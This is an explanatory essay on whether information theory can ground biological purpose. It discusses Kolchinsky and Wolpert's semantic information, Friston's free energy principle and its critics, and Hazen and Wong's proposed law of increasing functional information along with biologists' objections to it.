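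Critics object that some simple non-living systems also seem to meet the condition. A hurricane's winds draw heat and moisture from the sea, which in turn drive the winds. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, think closure is highly unlikely to exist outside biology, but accept that simpler kinds of self-maintenance, as in hurricanes, remain controversial.

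On this account, parts have functions in relation to a whole that maintains itself, but the whole organism has no further function, such as carrying genes.

### The rock, the mule and the salmon

A rock can last a long time without having a purpose. In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's terms, it has high viability but almost no semantic information. If continued existence were the goal of everything with a viability function, a granite boulder would achieve it better than any bird. Kolchinsky and Wolpert avoid this conclusion by defining an agent as a system with a lot of semantic information, which they suggest is necessary for life, though perhaps not sufficient. A bird then differs from a rock because its survival depends on information. This describes how birds stay alive but leaves open whether staying alive is their purpose. On the organisational view, a rock has no functions because its grains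 do nothing to maintain one another, so its semantic information doesn't need to be considered.

Information can help an individual survive without helping its lineage grow. A mule that remembers where to find water in a dry summer is more likely to survive, so its memory is valuable by Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure. But mules are almost always sterile, so the memory has little or no fitness value, because it doesn't help a lineage grow except perhaps by helping relatives.

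Pacific salmon are the opposite case. Most return from the sea to the river where they hatched, which they recognise by smell, and die within weeks of breeding. If the system is one adult salmon and the period is the two months after it sets out for the river, the salmon will be dead by the end of the period whether or not it finds its way home. Scrambling the match between the smell it remembers and the smells of the rivers would stop it getting home but would barely affect its survival, so the information has almost no viability value. If some of the lost fish stayed at sea and lived longer, the value would be negative, as it would be for an organism that used information to swim away from food. The memory still has a large fitness value, because the fish that get home leave offspring.

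Kolchinsky and Wolpert's framework can recover this result if the system is the whole salmon population and the period is many generations, because scrambling the fishes' memories would then threaten the population. But this makes a fish's memory worthless over two months and vital over fifty years, and the scientist chooses the period. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest a more objective rule: choose whichever system and period give the most semantic information. This could help to identify systems that rely heavily on information, but it would not show that a salmon's own interests lie with the population.

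The organisational view faces the same difficulty, because a salmon's eggs do nothing to maintain the fish that lays them. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, reply that parent and offspring can belong to a single self-maintaining organisation that extends over time. Breeding and the homing that makes it possible then have functions in the same sense that the heart does. The drawback is that what is maintained is no longer the individual fish, and a salmon's body can be working exactly as it should while it dies.

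## The free energy principle: organisms as systems that avoid surprise

Kolchinsky and Wolpert assumed that a system can last or perish, and asked how much its information helps it to last. The neuroscientist Karl Friston, of University College London, ties information more closely to existence. According to his free energy principle, anything that stays distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it were working out what lies outside it and acting to avoid surprise. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, put this informally as "anything that exists is actively seeking evidence for its existence." If that is literally true, the existence of living things consists of gathering information, which is a stronger claim than that information is useful to them.

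Friston first proposed the principle as a theory of the brain. It drew on predictive coding, the hypothesis that layers of neurons exchange predictions and errors. He later extended the principle to all living things, and then to physical things in general. The principle's "free energy" is a statistical quantity, which *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (2009) distinguishes from the free energy of thermodynamics.

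### Inside, outside and in between

The argument starts from the point behind Kolchinsky and Wolpert's viability measure, that living things occupy very few of the states open to them. A fish is nearly always in water, and a person's temperature is nearly always close to 37°C. The surprisal of a state is the negative logarithm of its probability for a given kind of thing, so a state with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit and one with probability 1/1,024 has 10 bits. *On the map-territory fallacy fallacy* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2022) uses the example of a fish out of water, which is in a state of high surprisal whether or not it feels surprised. A thing's average surprisal is its entropy, so a fish that keeps to its usual states keeps its entropy low.

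The next step separates the thing from its surroundings. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that makes the inside and outside statistically independent for anyone who knows the state of the blanket. If μ stands for the internal states, η for the external ones and b for the blanket,

p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b).

*Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics* gives two examples of a Markov blanket. Sensory receptors and muscles separate a brain from the world, and the cell membrane and protein filaments separate the inside of a bacillus from its surroundings. Friston divides the blanket into sensory states, which the inside does not directly influence, and active states, which the outside does not directly influence.

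For each state of the blanket, there is a typical state inside and a typical state outside. A scientist can therefore treat the inside as standing for a set of probabilities about the outside, which Friston calls its beliefs. Variational free energy combines the surprisal of an observation with a penalty for inaccurate beliefs about its cause:

F = −log2 p(o) + Σ q(c) log2 [q(c) / p(c|o)],

where o is the observation, c ranges over its possible causes, q(c) is the system's belief in each cause and p(c|o) is the best belief given the observation. The penalty is zero when the beliefs are the best ones and positive otherwise, so free energy is an upper bound on surprisal.

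Suppose that half of all nights are windy, and that a twig near a roosting bird snaps on 18% of windy nights and on 2% of still ones, when the cause is usually a cat. Overall, a twig snaps on 10% of nights, so hearing one has a surprisal of −log2 0.1, or 3.32 bits. The chance that the night is windy is then 0.9. A bird that treats wind and cat as equally likely pays a penalty of

0.5 log2 (0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log2 (0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.74 bits,

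and its free energy is 4.06 bits.

The bird can reduce its free energy to 3.32 bits by correcting its beliefs to 0.9 and 0.1. Changing its beliefs further won't help, because the twig did snap. But the bird can also act, for instance by roosting where twigs seldom snap. A night without a snap has a probability of 0.9 and a surprisal of 0.15 bits. Friston calls this combination of perception and action active inference. Free energy is useful because calculating surprisal directly means summing over every possible cause of an observation, which is seldom practical when there are many.

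In statistics, the "evidence" for a model is the probability the model gives to the data. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the evidence, so reducing surprisal increases the evidence. If we treat the bird as a model of the world birds live in, everything typical that happens to it is evidence for that model. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy calls this "self-evidencing."

### What "minimises" can mean

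The mathematical core of the principle is an equation for systems in a steady state, where the probabilities of the states no longer change. The average motion of such a system from state x is

f(x) = (Q − Γ) ∇ℑ(x),

where ℑ(x) is the surprisal of x, ∇ℑ(x) is its slope and Γ is the strength of the random disturbances. The Γ term carries the system downhill towards more probable states, which offsets the scattering effect of the disturbances. The Q term carries it round among equally probable states, as in a repeating rhythm. According to *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024), one can always describe a system with a Markov blanket as flowing down a slope of surprisal.

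A tiny weight hanging on a thread in thick oil fits this description. Molecules jostle it, and its positions form a bell curve centred on the lowest point. Its surprisal is about 0.7 bits above the minimum at one standard deviation from the centre, and about 2.9 bits above at two, so its surprisal falls whenever it drifts back towards the centre. Gravity pulls it back, and it does not hang there in order to gather evidence. The probabilities describe where gravity and the jostling have put it.

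Here, "minimises" describes a trajectory. It could instead describe a function, if natural selection kept certain brain circuits because they reduce prediction errors, or a goal, as when a thirsty person sets out to find water. "Exists to pump blood" can have the same three meanings. The derivation supports only the trajectory meaning, because it doesn't mention ancestors or intentions. Whether brains have the function of reducing prediction error depends on how they evolved, and they may not have it.

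Supporters of the principle often use the language of goals anyway. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, say that a "teleological (Bayesian) interpretation" lets us think of any system with a Markov blanket as a rudimentary agent that optimises the evidence for its own existence. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) equates minimising surprise with maximising the "value" of a particle's state.

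Equating probability with value implies that whatever is typical is good. Pacific salmon typically die after breeding, so one that stayed at sea and lived longer would be in a more surprising state. Low surprisal therefore need not mean survival. The probabilities also depend on what kind of thing we take the system to be. Lying on a fishmonger's slab is very improbable for a live fish but ordinary for a dead one, so the fish's death counts as a failure only if we have already chosen the live fish as the standard.

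Friston and colleagues say openly that they define a "thing" by its Markov blanket and assume it is in a steady state. In applications, the modeller writes down a generative model, which gives probabilities for causes and the observations they produce. The model's priors, the probabilities set in advance, then determine the steady state. A simulated animal therefore seeks warmth or food because the modeller made those states probable.

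### The dark room

An old objection to the free energy principle is that if organisms avoid surprise, they should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Godfrey-Smith repeats it in a recent book, arguing that perception and action must have some further point because "There's more to life than that." A 2026 review of the textbook *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes the passage and gives the standard reply that surprise is always relative to a particular model.

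Suppose a person's model gives total darkness and silence a probability of one in a thousand at any moment, while a bat's model gives it one in two. Nothing changes in the room, so the entropy of the sensations is zero for both, but each moment has a surprisal of about 10 bits for the person and 1 bit for the bat. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) draws the same distinction between surprise itself and surprise given a model. It traces the model's priors to learning and to natural selection, which, for example, has made animals averse to dehydration.

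*The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024) agrees that this reply solves the dark-room problem. It rejects a different reply, which is that agents leave the room because they are optimistic about what they will find outside. By the same reasoning, an agent suited to dark rooms would be optimistic when it entered one.

The standard reply answers the objection, but it uses "expect" in an unusual sense. People in a famine can predict with near certainty that they will be hungry tomorrow. If expecting meant predicting, a good meal would surprise them more than hunger, so they would have no reason to look for food. The theory therefore needs some of their expectations to stay fixed however often experience contradicts them, and such expectations are preferences expressed as probabilities.

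*Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* shows that an agent modelled without preferences minimizes free energy when its beliefs fit its environment, while an agent modelled with preferences must also reach the situations it prefers. The principle can therefore describe a person leaving a dark room, but the explanation of why people prefer lit rooms has to come from evolution and learning.

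### Boundaries in the model and in the world

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in the 1980s to simplify calculations with networks of variables. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues argue that Friston and his collaborators have turned a feature of a scientist's model (a "Pearl blanket") into what is supposed to be a real boundary between an organism and the world (a "Friston blanket"). This step needs assumptions that Pearl's mathematics does not supply. *Multiscale integration*, for example, simply identifies a cell's Markov blanket with its outer membrane.

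Bruineberg and colleagues criticise a simulation that Friston published in 2013, in which particles in a "primordial soup" attract, repel and affect one another at short range. Friston recorded which particles influenced which, labelled the eight most densely connected ones as internal, and identified their Markov blanket. The blanket particles surrounded the internal ones, much like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues reply that this is to be expected when particles affect only their neighbours. They also object that Friston counted the electrochemical influences between particles but ignored the mechanical forces, without saying why.

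Their knee-jerk example shows how a blanket can fail to match a body. A doctor's hammer can set off the spinal neurons that make a patient's leg kick, and so can a command from the patient's brain. In a network of these events, the blanket of any variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. If the brain's command is the internal state, its blanket includes the spinal neurons, which are its effect, and the hammer, which is another cause of that effect. The doctor's hammer is then part of the patient's boundary. Treating the spinal neurons as internal doesn't help, because anyone else who moves the patient's leg will then be part of the blanket. The blanket also changes if the modeller adds finer detail, such as the tendon between the hammer and the nerves.

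Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer make a related criticism from the enactive tradition, which studies how living things produce and maintain themselves. They argue that an organism sets itself apart from its surroundings through a process, which supporters of the free energy principle confuse with a Markov blanket. This matters for purpose because a cell that makes its own membrane is doing something that can go wrong, while a Markov blanket is defined by statistical independence between two sets of variables, which is not an activity.

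Ramstead and colleagues deny that they confuse a model with the world. They distinguish the scientist's model of the system from a second model, which is the way some parts of the system track other parts. They treat anything whose states estimate the statistics of something else as performing inference, and say this is only an "as if" description. This answers the charge of confusion, but it makes "inference" a very broad term. They also point out that a Markov blanket has two sides, and conclude that "the environment of a particle is also an agent that models the particle." By this standard, a pond gathers evidence about the frog just as the frog gathers evidence about the pond. The equations don't single out the frog's point of view, and mutual information likewise doesn't identify which variable is the receiver.

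### Repairs to the mathematics

Other critics accepted the project and checked the proofs. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found that Friston and his collaborators had treated two definitions of a Markov blanket as equivalent. One requires that the inside and outside do not directly influence each other, and the other that they are statistically independent given the blanket. Biehl and colleagues gave counterexamples showing that neither definition implies the other.

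Two systems that don't influence each other directly can still be correlated given the present state of the boundary between them, because the boundary's past states also affected both. Suppose two people never meet and are linked only by a newspaper they both read. Knowing what is in today's edition does not make their opinions independent, because both also remember last week's.

Biehl and colleagues also showed that the central "free energy lemma," as Friston stated it in 2013, is false. Its proof inferred from a zero slope that the system's beliefs were the best possible ones, but the slope can also be zero where the beliefs fall short of that. They added that their results did not rule out the general idea, or affect models that simply assume an agent that minimises free energy. Friston and colleagues replied that some of the observations were correct but that none undermined the principle,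 which they said applies only to systems that satisfy both definitions. They admitted that early versions had not stated this restriction.

*How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) examines the simplest systems that could satisfy both conditions, in which the variables influence one another weakly and in direct proportion to their values. Only a narrow range of these systems met the conditions. Apart from special cases, the organism and its environment had to influence each other symmetrically, which is rare in living things. For example, the sun affects a lizard's skin far more than the skin affects the sun.

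They also found that even when the conditions held, the principle could be used to predict little about what a system would do. It describes the average direction of change for a given state of the blanket, and an average can differ from every individual case. A pendulum passing its lowest point is moving left half the time and right half the time, so its average velocity there is zero, although it never stops there. In one of their examples, a system spirals in towards a resting point while its average flow points away from it.

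Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, called these criticisms "mathematically correct" but not fatal. He proposed restating the principle using the probabilities of whole paths through time, which would preserve a system's history. He also conceded that the principle reveals little about the systems Aguilera and colleagues studied because, he wrote, "linear systems are not interesting." Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accepted that the critics had found an ambiguity in earlier papers but thought they had misread how the minima of surprisal and free energy are related.

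Reformulating the principle in terms of paths is a reasonable fix, and Friston and others have since worked on such a version. But it does not help explain purpose. In the path version, surprisal measures how far a path departs from the expected one, so a system that minimises it is still only doing what such systems typically do.

### A principle that nothing could refute

Ramstead and colleagues say that their approach formalises the truism that "on average, systems will do what it is that they do on average." Critics have long complained that such a principle is empty. The forum post *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* calls it an unfalsifiable tautology, but says that more specific hypotheses about parts of the brain can be true or false. Vicente Raja and colleagues named the problem "the Markov blanket trick," in which a scientist draws a blanket around part of a system after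 the fact and can then redescribe any behaviour as inference.

Kirchhoff and colleagues themselves apply the scheme to pendulums. In the 17th century, Christiaan Huygens noticed that two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam fall into step. The clocks influence each other through the beam, so it can serve as a Markov blanket, and each clock then counts as inferring the other's motion. Kirchhoff and colleagues call this "mere" active inference and reserve "adaptive" active inference for organisms, which can choose actions by their likely consequences. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on how the organism is built. Clocks and organisms both have Markov blankets, so having one cannot be what makes an organism an agent.

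Ramstead and colleagues agree with critics that the free energy principle is unfalsifiable. They compare trying to refute it to trying to refute calculus, and say that only the particular models scientists build with it can be wrong. They also claim that it yields the best possible model of a system, given what the scientist knows, because it is mathematically equivalent to a standard method in physics for choosing the most spread-out probabilities consistent with the known facts. But they add that an account of any actual system depends mostly on the generative model, which the modeller has to supply.

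This defence is coherent, and many useful tools in science are mathematical frameworks that no experiment could refute. But if the principle is such a framework, it cannot also be a discovery about what life is for. Calculus can describe both a child's growth and a fire's spread without showing what either exists for.

The principle was still actively disputed in 2025 and 2026. *The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory* (2025) calls for scientists to retire it, arguing that it has not produced a single new, testable prediction about the brain or behaviour. Robertson, Kiverstein and Kirchhoff defend a more favourable view of the models built with it. They accuse some sceptics of a "literalist fallacy," the assumption that anyone who thinks a model is true must believe that organisms literally carry out its equations. A model can leave things out and still be partly true, and they cite the success of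 active inference models of eye movements as evidence that some models built with the principle are. That success supports the eye-movement models but gives little support to the principle itself, which would have survived if they had failed.

Friston returned to the phrase "as if" in *The Physics of 'As If'*, part of a 2025 symposium on Kirchhoff's book *The Idealized Mind*. He says the phrase expresses a mathematical equivalence, which licenses "a teleological or functionalist interpretation of any brain at a suitable scale." He compares this to treating the moon as a sphere, which is exact enough for an astronomer plotting its orbit but useless to someone choosing a landing site. Kirchhoff answers in *Response to Karl Friston* that such descriptions are exact only under idealised conditions, just as Galileo's law that a ball rolling down one side of a U-shaped track will climb to the same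 height on the other holds only without friction. He thinks the free energy principle is valid in the same way and that this does not discredit it.

However, if Friston can use this equivalence to describe the brain's activity as inference, a sceptic can equally use it to describe the inference as ordinary physical activity. Choosing the teleological description requires a further reason, such as evidence that selection shaped the brain to make predictions.

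Some researchers narrowed the claims in 2026. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) identifies the principle's generality as the main target of criticism. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026) treats the existence of a blanket as a hypothesis that, unlike the principle, can be falsified. It simulates two chemicals that react and spread, forming spots that grow and divide somewhat as cells do, and tests whether a boundary defined by the flow of chemicals statistically separates the inside of a spot from the outside.

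*A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes a general theory of agency that uses Markov blankets and active inference only to redescribe systems. It denies that having a Markov blanket makes something alive or an agent. Instead, it bases agency on closure, the mutual dependence among parts that Mossio and colleagues use to define biological functions.

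## Functional information and the proposed law that it increases

The free energy principle covers anything that keeps a boundary, so it gives no reason to single out one of an organism's activities as its purpose. In a 2003 article in *Nature*, the biologist Jack Szostak defined functional information by how rare the ability to do a particular job is among molecules of the same size. Twenty years later the mineralogist Robert Hazen, the astrobiologist Michael Wong and seven colleagues proposed a new law of nature, that functional information increases in minerals and stars as well as in living things. If they are right, and if "function" keeps its usual sense, the universe has a direction that looks much like a purpose.

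### How rare is a sequence that works?

Szostak worked on RNA, a chain of four kinds of base. Some short RNA strands fold up and grip a particular target molecule, and biochemists call these strands aptamers. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Everything in the Universe Turns More Complex*, Szostak objected that existing measures of complexity ignored what a molecule does. Andrey Kolmogorov's measure, for instance, depends on how briefly one can specify a string of symbols, so a random sequence scores high even if it is useless. Szostak's measure is

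I(E) = −log2 F(E),

where E is a level of performance at some chosen function and F(E) is the fraction of all possible configurations that reach that level or better.

There are 4^10 RNA sequences of ten bases, which is 1,048,576, or 2^20. Suppose that 1,024 of them bind a certain target tightly enough to count, and that one of these also binds a second target, which no other sequence can do. The functional information of that one molecule depends on the function:

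| Function | Sequences that perform it | Functional information |
|---|---|---|
| Bind the first target | 1,024 | 10 bits |
| Bind the second target | 1 | 20 bits |
| Be ten bases long | 1,048,576 | 0 bits |
| Bind a target that no sequence binds | 0 | Undefined |

Functional information is closely linked to Shannon's theory. Someone who knows only that a sequence has ten bases has 20 bits of uncertainty about which sequence it is. Learning that it binds the first target narrows the possibilities to 1,024, leaving 10 bits of uncertainty. The 10 bits removed are the functional information. The investigator chooses which row of the table to use.

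An object's function can also depend on things far away from it. Hazen, Griffin and colleagues (2007), in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity*, imagine ten-letter messages meant to bring a fire engine to the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. FIREONMAIN would work, and a few misspellings might too. They guess that about 1,000 of the 141 trillion possible strings would get a quick response, which comes to about 37 bits of functional information (they give 36). They measure performance by the probability that the fire department understands and responds. If nobody at the station could read English, FIREONMAIN would lose its function even though its letters hadn't changed.

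### RNA in a test tube, programs in a computer

Biochemists can measure functional information in RNA because they can make enormous random samples. They pour up to 10^16 random sequences into a tube coated with the target, wash away whatever does not stick, copy the sequences that remain with a few mutations, and repeat. Hazen and colleagues report that James Carothers, Szostak and others did this in 2004 with GTP, a small molecule that cells use as a building block for RNA. The sequences that bound GTP fell into 11 classes with different sequences and folds. Binding ten times as tightly took about 10 more bits, so sequences that did so were about a thousand times rarer.

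A sample of 10^16 sequences, or about 2^53, would probably not include one with much more than 53 bits of functional information, though a strand of 100 bases can have up to 200 bits.

Hazen and colleagues also used Avida, a software world whose "organisms" are small computer programs, because they could sample it more easily. In much Avida research the programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Here the researchers generated programs at random, up to ten million at a time, each a string of 100 to 500 instructions from a set of 26. About one program in a thousand could perform at least one logical or arithmetic operation, which corresponds to 10 bits of functional information. No program of four instructions or fewer could perform any.

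Next they graded programs by how many times each performed a given operation. Among programs of 300 instructions, those that performed the logical operation "not-and" more often were rarer, but the rarity jumped abruptly between 48 and 49 performances and again between 58 and 59. The jumps recurred every time they repeated the experiment. They explain the jumps by proposing that there are several unrelated ways of doing the task, each with its own maximum number of performances, and that a whole class of programs drops out when the required number exceeds its maximum. Rarity changed smoothly when they graded random strings of 100 digits by the number of 1s, where there is only one way to score.

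The programs in the 2007 paper did not mutate or compete, although Quanta Magazine describes the work as a simulation in which algorithms evolved and their functional information rose over time, sometimes in leaps like those in the history of life. The jumps in functional information occur between one level of performance and the next, not over time, so they only weakly support the idea that evolution was bound to leap to complex cells or to animals.

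The mathematician William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design, drew a different conclusion from similar arithmetic. He says a thing has "specified complexity" if it fits a pattern that can be stated independently and is too improbable to have arisen by chance, with the cut-off at about 500 bits. He argues that only intelligence produces specified complexity, so living things had a designer. The biologist Wesley Elsberry and the computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit replied that Dembski switches between two ways of calculating the probability. Consider a program that writes out any series of 500 coin tosses twice. If all strings of 1,000 digits are equally likely, the chance that the second half repeats the first is 1 in 2^500, so this trivial program has produced 500 bits of specified complexity. If one uses the probability given the program, the chance is 1 and the specified complexity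 vanishes. To apply the second method to an eye, one must already know how likely evolution was to produce it, which is what the argument was meant to settle. A contributor to the forum thread *Biocomplexity article by William Dembski scores 2* adds that nothing in the concept shows that repeated rounds of natural selection cannot reach high values. Biochemists use repeated rounds of selection to get good aptamers.

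### A law for stars, minerals and cells

*On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (Wong, Cleland and colleagues, 2023) applies functional information well beyond molecules. It starts from the way physicists found earlier laws. A falling apple and the orbiting Moon seemed unrelated until Newton described both as masses attracted by gravity. Wong and colleagues think that stars, minerals and living things are alike in an equally deep way. Each consists of many units that can combine in a vast number of ways, and some process keeps producing new combinations, some of which last because of a function they perform. They propose that functional information will increase wherever this happens. They hold that this "law of increasing functional information" is consistent with the second law of thermodynamics but may not follow from it.

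The non-living examples of the proposed law are chemical elements and minerals, both of which have become more varied over time. The first stars formed mostly from hydrogen and helium, and successive rounds of fusion and explosion have since produced more than 100 elements and about 2,000 isotopes. The dust around aged stars contained some 20 minerals, and mineralogists now recognise more than 5,900 on Earth.

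Wong and colleagues distinguish three kinds of selection. The first, static persistence, is the survival of stable arrangements of matter. A mineral from Earth's mantle can last at the surface, where another form would be more stable, because the surroundings do not supply the energy needed to convert it. The second, dynamic persistence, is the survival of a process whose material keeps changing, such as a hurricane that draws in new air or an animal that eats and excretes. Here a function is any process that affects the system or its surroundings, and selection favours functions that help the system persist. A fire keeps going by heating nearby fuel until it ignites, and a star keeps going because the heat of fusion balances its gravity.

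The last kind, novelty generation, favours systems that can keep developing new functions. Flight, for example, gave several groups of animals new ways to feed and breed. Wong and colleagues suggest that curiosity has served humans similarly, and that art and music may have begun as a means of holding communities together.

Their most specific proposal concerns Saturn's moon Titan, where sunlight breaks up methane in the atmosphere and releases hydrogen. Something at the surface seems to be absorbing hydrogen. Wong and colleagues suggest that acetylene on the ground may be turning into graphene, a form of carbon that holds hydrogen well. If the stored hydrogen then helped to rebuild methane, the graphene would help maintain the atmosphere that supplies its ingredients. Other likely products, such as acetonitrile, hold hydrogen poorly and would not sustain this cycle. NASA's Dragonfly, a rotorcraft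 designed to sample Titan's surface, may show whether the graphene is there.

### What the law adds to selection

The law applies only where there is selection for some function. In a tube of aptamers, for example, each round of selection leaves strands that bind more tightly. Fewer sequences can reach a high level of binding than a low one, so the fraction that can, F, falls, and its negative logarithm, I, rises. Next Big Idea Club's *This New Theory Upends 150 Years of Established Science* summarises Hazen and Wong's case in these steps. But the second step, from tighter binding to higher I, is true by definition, because every sequence that reaches a high level of binding also reaches a lower one. Once selection is assumed, the law therefore adds only the claim that selection improves whatever it selects for, measured in bits.

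Selection for a function does not guarantee that functional information rises, because mutation or chance can outweigh it. Suppose the best binder in a population leaves 1.1 copies for every one that its rivals leave, but mutations ruin a fifth of its copies. It then leaves only 0.88 working copies for every one of theirs, so it will dwindle even though selection favours it in every generation. In a small population, it could also die out by chance. Restricting the law to cases where selection is strong enough to outweigh mutation and chance would make it a tautology.

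Wong and colleagues point out that functional information can also rise because the space of possibilities expands. This part of the theory is less trivial, but it has an odd consequence. Suppose four new bases become available, making eight, and no sequence containing any of them can bind the first target. There are now 8^10, or 2^30, possible sequences of ten bases, and still 1,024 binders. Each binder therefore has 20 bits instead of 10, although it has not changed and binds no better. Wong and colleagues attribute the rise in minerals' functional information partly to the growing supply of different elements. Some of that rise may therefore be of this kind, with old minerals gaining bits because there are more possible combinations of elements that do not form lasting minerals.

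Whether stability is a function is the harder question for the non-living cases. Hazen told Quanta Magazine that, for a mineral, the word implies only that some selective process favours one entity over many other potential combinations. By that standard, stability would seem to count as a function even in a sample of carbon that is half carbon-12, which is stable, and half carbon-14, which is radioactive. After about 5,700 years, half of the carbon-14 will have decayed, and carbon-12 will make up two-thirds of the remaining carbon. The share of lasting nuclei has increased, as static persistence requires, but the half-life of carbon-14 already predicts this. Nobody would say that carbon-12 exists in order to last. The atoms left no descendants, and their durability does not explain why they exist, whereas the pumping of ancestral hearts helps explain why there are hearts today.

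Dynamic persistence is closer to biology, because a fire's heat helps to keep the fire going. It also shares a problem with philosophical accounts that base functions on self-maintenance, because both seem to imply that hurricanes have functions.

For the same reason, it is hard to choose a function outside biology. In 2007 Hazen and colleagues suggested that one might define the function of sand ripples as dissipating energy from the water flowing over them. In 2023 Wong, Hazen and colleagues suggested measuring the function of dunes by how strong a disturbance they can withstand. Both are reasonable properties to study, but no physical fact about the sand makes either one its function, and the two measures may rank the same dunes differently. Wong and colleagues reply that a quantity can depend on context without being subjective. That is true of the value calculated once a function has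 been chosen. But the proposed law says that functional information increases, and whether it does can depend on who chooses the function.

Some of the proposal does go beyond the definitions. It makes empirical claims about how often all three conditions hold together in nature, whether new possibilities keep opening up, and whether there is any general selection for novelty. Any of these claims could be false. For example, the functional information of a pool of ten-base RNAs cannot exceed 20 bits, however long selection continues.

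### Two biologists object

Meredith Root-Bernstein, of France's natural history museum, objected to the law in *Evolution is not driven by and toward increasing information and complexity* (2024), a letter to the journal that had published it. Root-Bernstein argued that the law's talk of "selection for" function does not match how evolutionary biologists think of selection, that complexity evolves like any other trait, that the law overlooks how common simple things are, and that it puts human beings at the centre.

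In *Reply to Root-Bernstein*, Wong, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) call the first point a matter of semantics. They say they never supposed that an agent drives nature towards a goal, and they compare information to mass, which is measurable but is not an agent that causes gravity. They add that simple things are common partly because some systems, including atoms and minerals, are bounded and approach a limit. They say bacteria look simple only when viewed as single cells, since most live in communities that share nutrients and divide labour.

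Wong and colleagues convincingly deny that the law involves an agent, which rules out one reading of it. Their comparison with mass is less convincing, because nobody has to choose a function before weighing an apple. Their reply about bacteria changes the system in question from the cell to the community, and by the end of the letter they are discussing the whole biosphere. They say its functional information has "clearly increased" over four billion years, but they do not say for which function. Biologists can agree that the biosphere contains more kinds of organism than it once did without knowing how to turn that into a fraction of possible biospheres.

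The harshest criticism came from Michael Lynch, an evolutionary geneticist at Arizona State University. In *Complexity myths and the misappropriation of evolutionary theory* (2025), Lynch attacks both the law and assembly theory, a rival approach from the chemist Lee Cronin and the physicist Sara Walker. Assembly theory measures an object's complexity by the fewest steps needed to build it from its parts. Lynch calls the proposed measures so flawed that they are "devoid of meaning" and sees no evidence that natural selection relentlessly favors complexity.

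The biologist Jerry Coyne quotes Michael Lynch's argument at length in the blog post *Michael Lynch takes apart two attempts to forge new evolutionary "laws"* (Why Evolution Is True, 2025). Cells with a nucleus have more elaborate ribosomes than bacteria, but they do not make proteins faster or more accurately, and they grow more slowly. Many parasites have simplified genomes. Coyne adds the example of the tapeworm, which has lost its digestive system and much of its sensory equipment.

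Lynch also explains how complexity can grow without improvement. Suppose a gene that works in both the liver and the brain is duplicated. Mutations then disable one copy in the liver and the other in the brain, so the animal needs both genes to do what one did before. Lynch argues that such changes are a burden, since extra DNA uses energy and offers more places where harmful mutations can occur, and that they accumulate mainly where populations are small and selection is too weak to remove them. He therefore sees most of the growth in the complexity of genomes and molecules as a by-product of inefficient selection. Lynch holds that this growth happened in only a few lineages, but Coyne disagrees, arguing that most multicellular organisms are more complex than their ancestors.

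In the 2023 paper, Wong and colleagues allow that a shrinking system may lose some functions and still gain functional information for the function under selection, and a tapeworm is presumably very good at living in an intestine. So neither the loss of a gut nor the growth of a brain would count against the law. This answers the tapeworm objection, but it breaks the law's link with complexity, which is what made the law interesting. The duplicated gene and the elaborate ribosome also break that link, since they add complexity without raising the level of function. Lynch seems to be right that a measure of functional information would not track what most people mean by the growing complexity of life.

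### Measuring it

Walker objects that the proposed law may not be testable. "What would the experiment look for? How would it be controlled?" she asked when Quanta Magazine consulted her. She has a competing theory, but her questions are good ones, and Hazen conceded much of her point. He told the magazine that one cannot calculate functional information for most physical objects, even in principle, and that there is no way to quantify it for a single living cell. He compared the problem to the asteroid belt, whose exact dynamics also cannot be calculated, although engineers can describe them well enough to steer spacecraft through.

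Engineers can track the larger asteroids, estimate the error in their calculations, and reduce it with more observations. The comparison with a cell fails because calculating its functional information would require knowing how many of all possible arrangements of its matter would work at least as well, including kinds of life that nobody has thought of. If the function is being alive, the estimate that Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite for the atoms of an *E. coli* bacterium gives an upper limit of 46 million bits. Counting the other living arrangements of the same atoms would lower that figure by an unknown amount.

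Whether or not Dragonfly finds graphene on Titan, the result would bear little on the law, although Wong and colleagues call the self-sustaining methane cycle they imagine there a strong test of it. If Dragonfly finds graphene, they can say that selection for hydrogen storage has raised the functional information of Titan's surface. If it finds none, they can say that the surface did not select for hydrogen storage, so the law's condition did not hold. Finding graphene would still be good evidence for their chemistry.

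Hazen and Wong (2026) took the idea to a wider public in *Time's Second Arrow*, presenting it as a counterpart to the second law of thermodynamics, which gives time its first arrow. Kirkus Reviews gave the book a star, while Publishers Weekly called it "appealing but underwhelming." The geologist Graham Shields reviewed it in *Nature* on 31 August. According to Wang (2026), in *宇宙究竟在走向有序还是无序？* ("Is the universe heading towards order or disorder?"), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Shields found the book stimulating and expected years of debate, but thought its claim far from settled. The second law requires total disorder to grow, and Shields asked whether local order comes from an independent law or is only a local feature of that larger process. Answering this would require measuring functional information in natural systems, which is hard. On Shields's account, Hazen and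 Wong acknowledge that they have not answered every objection satisfactorily.

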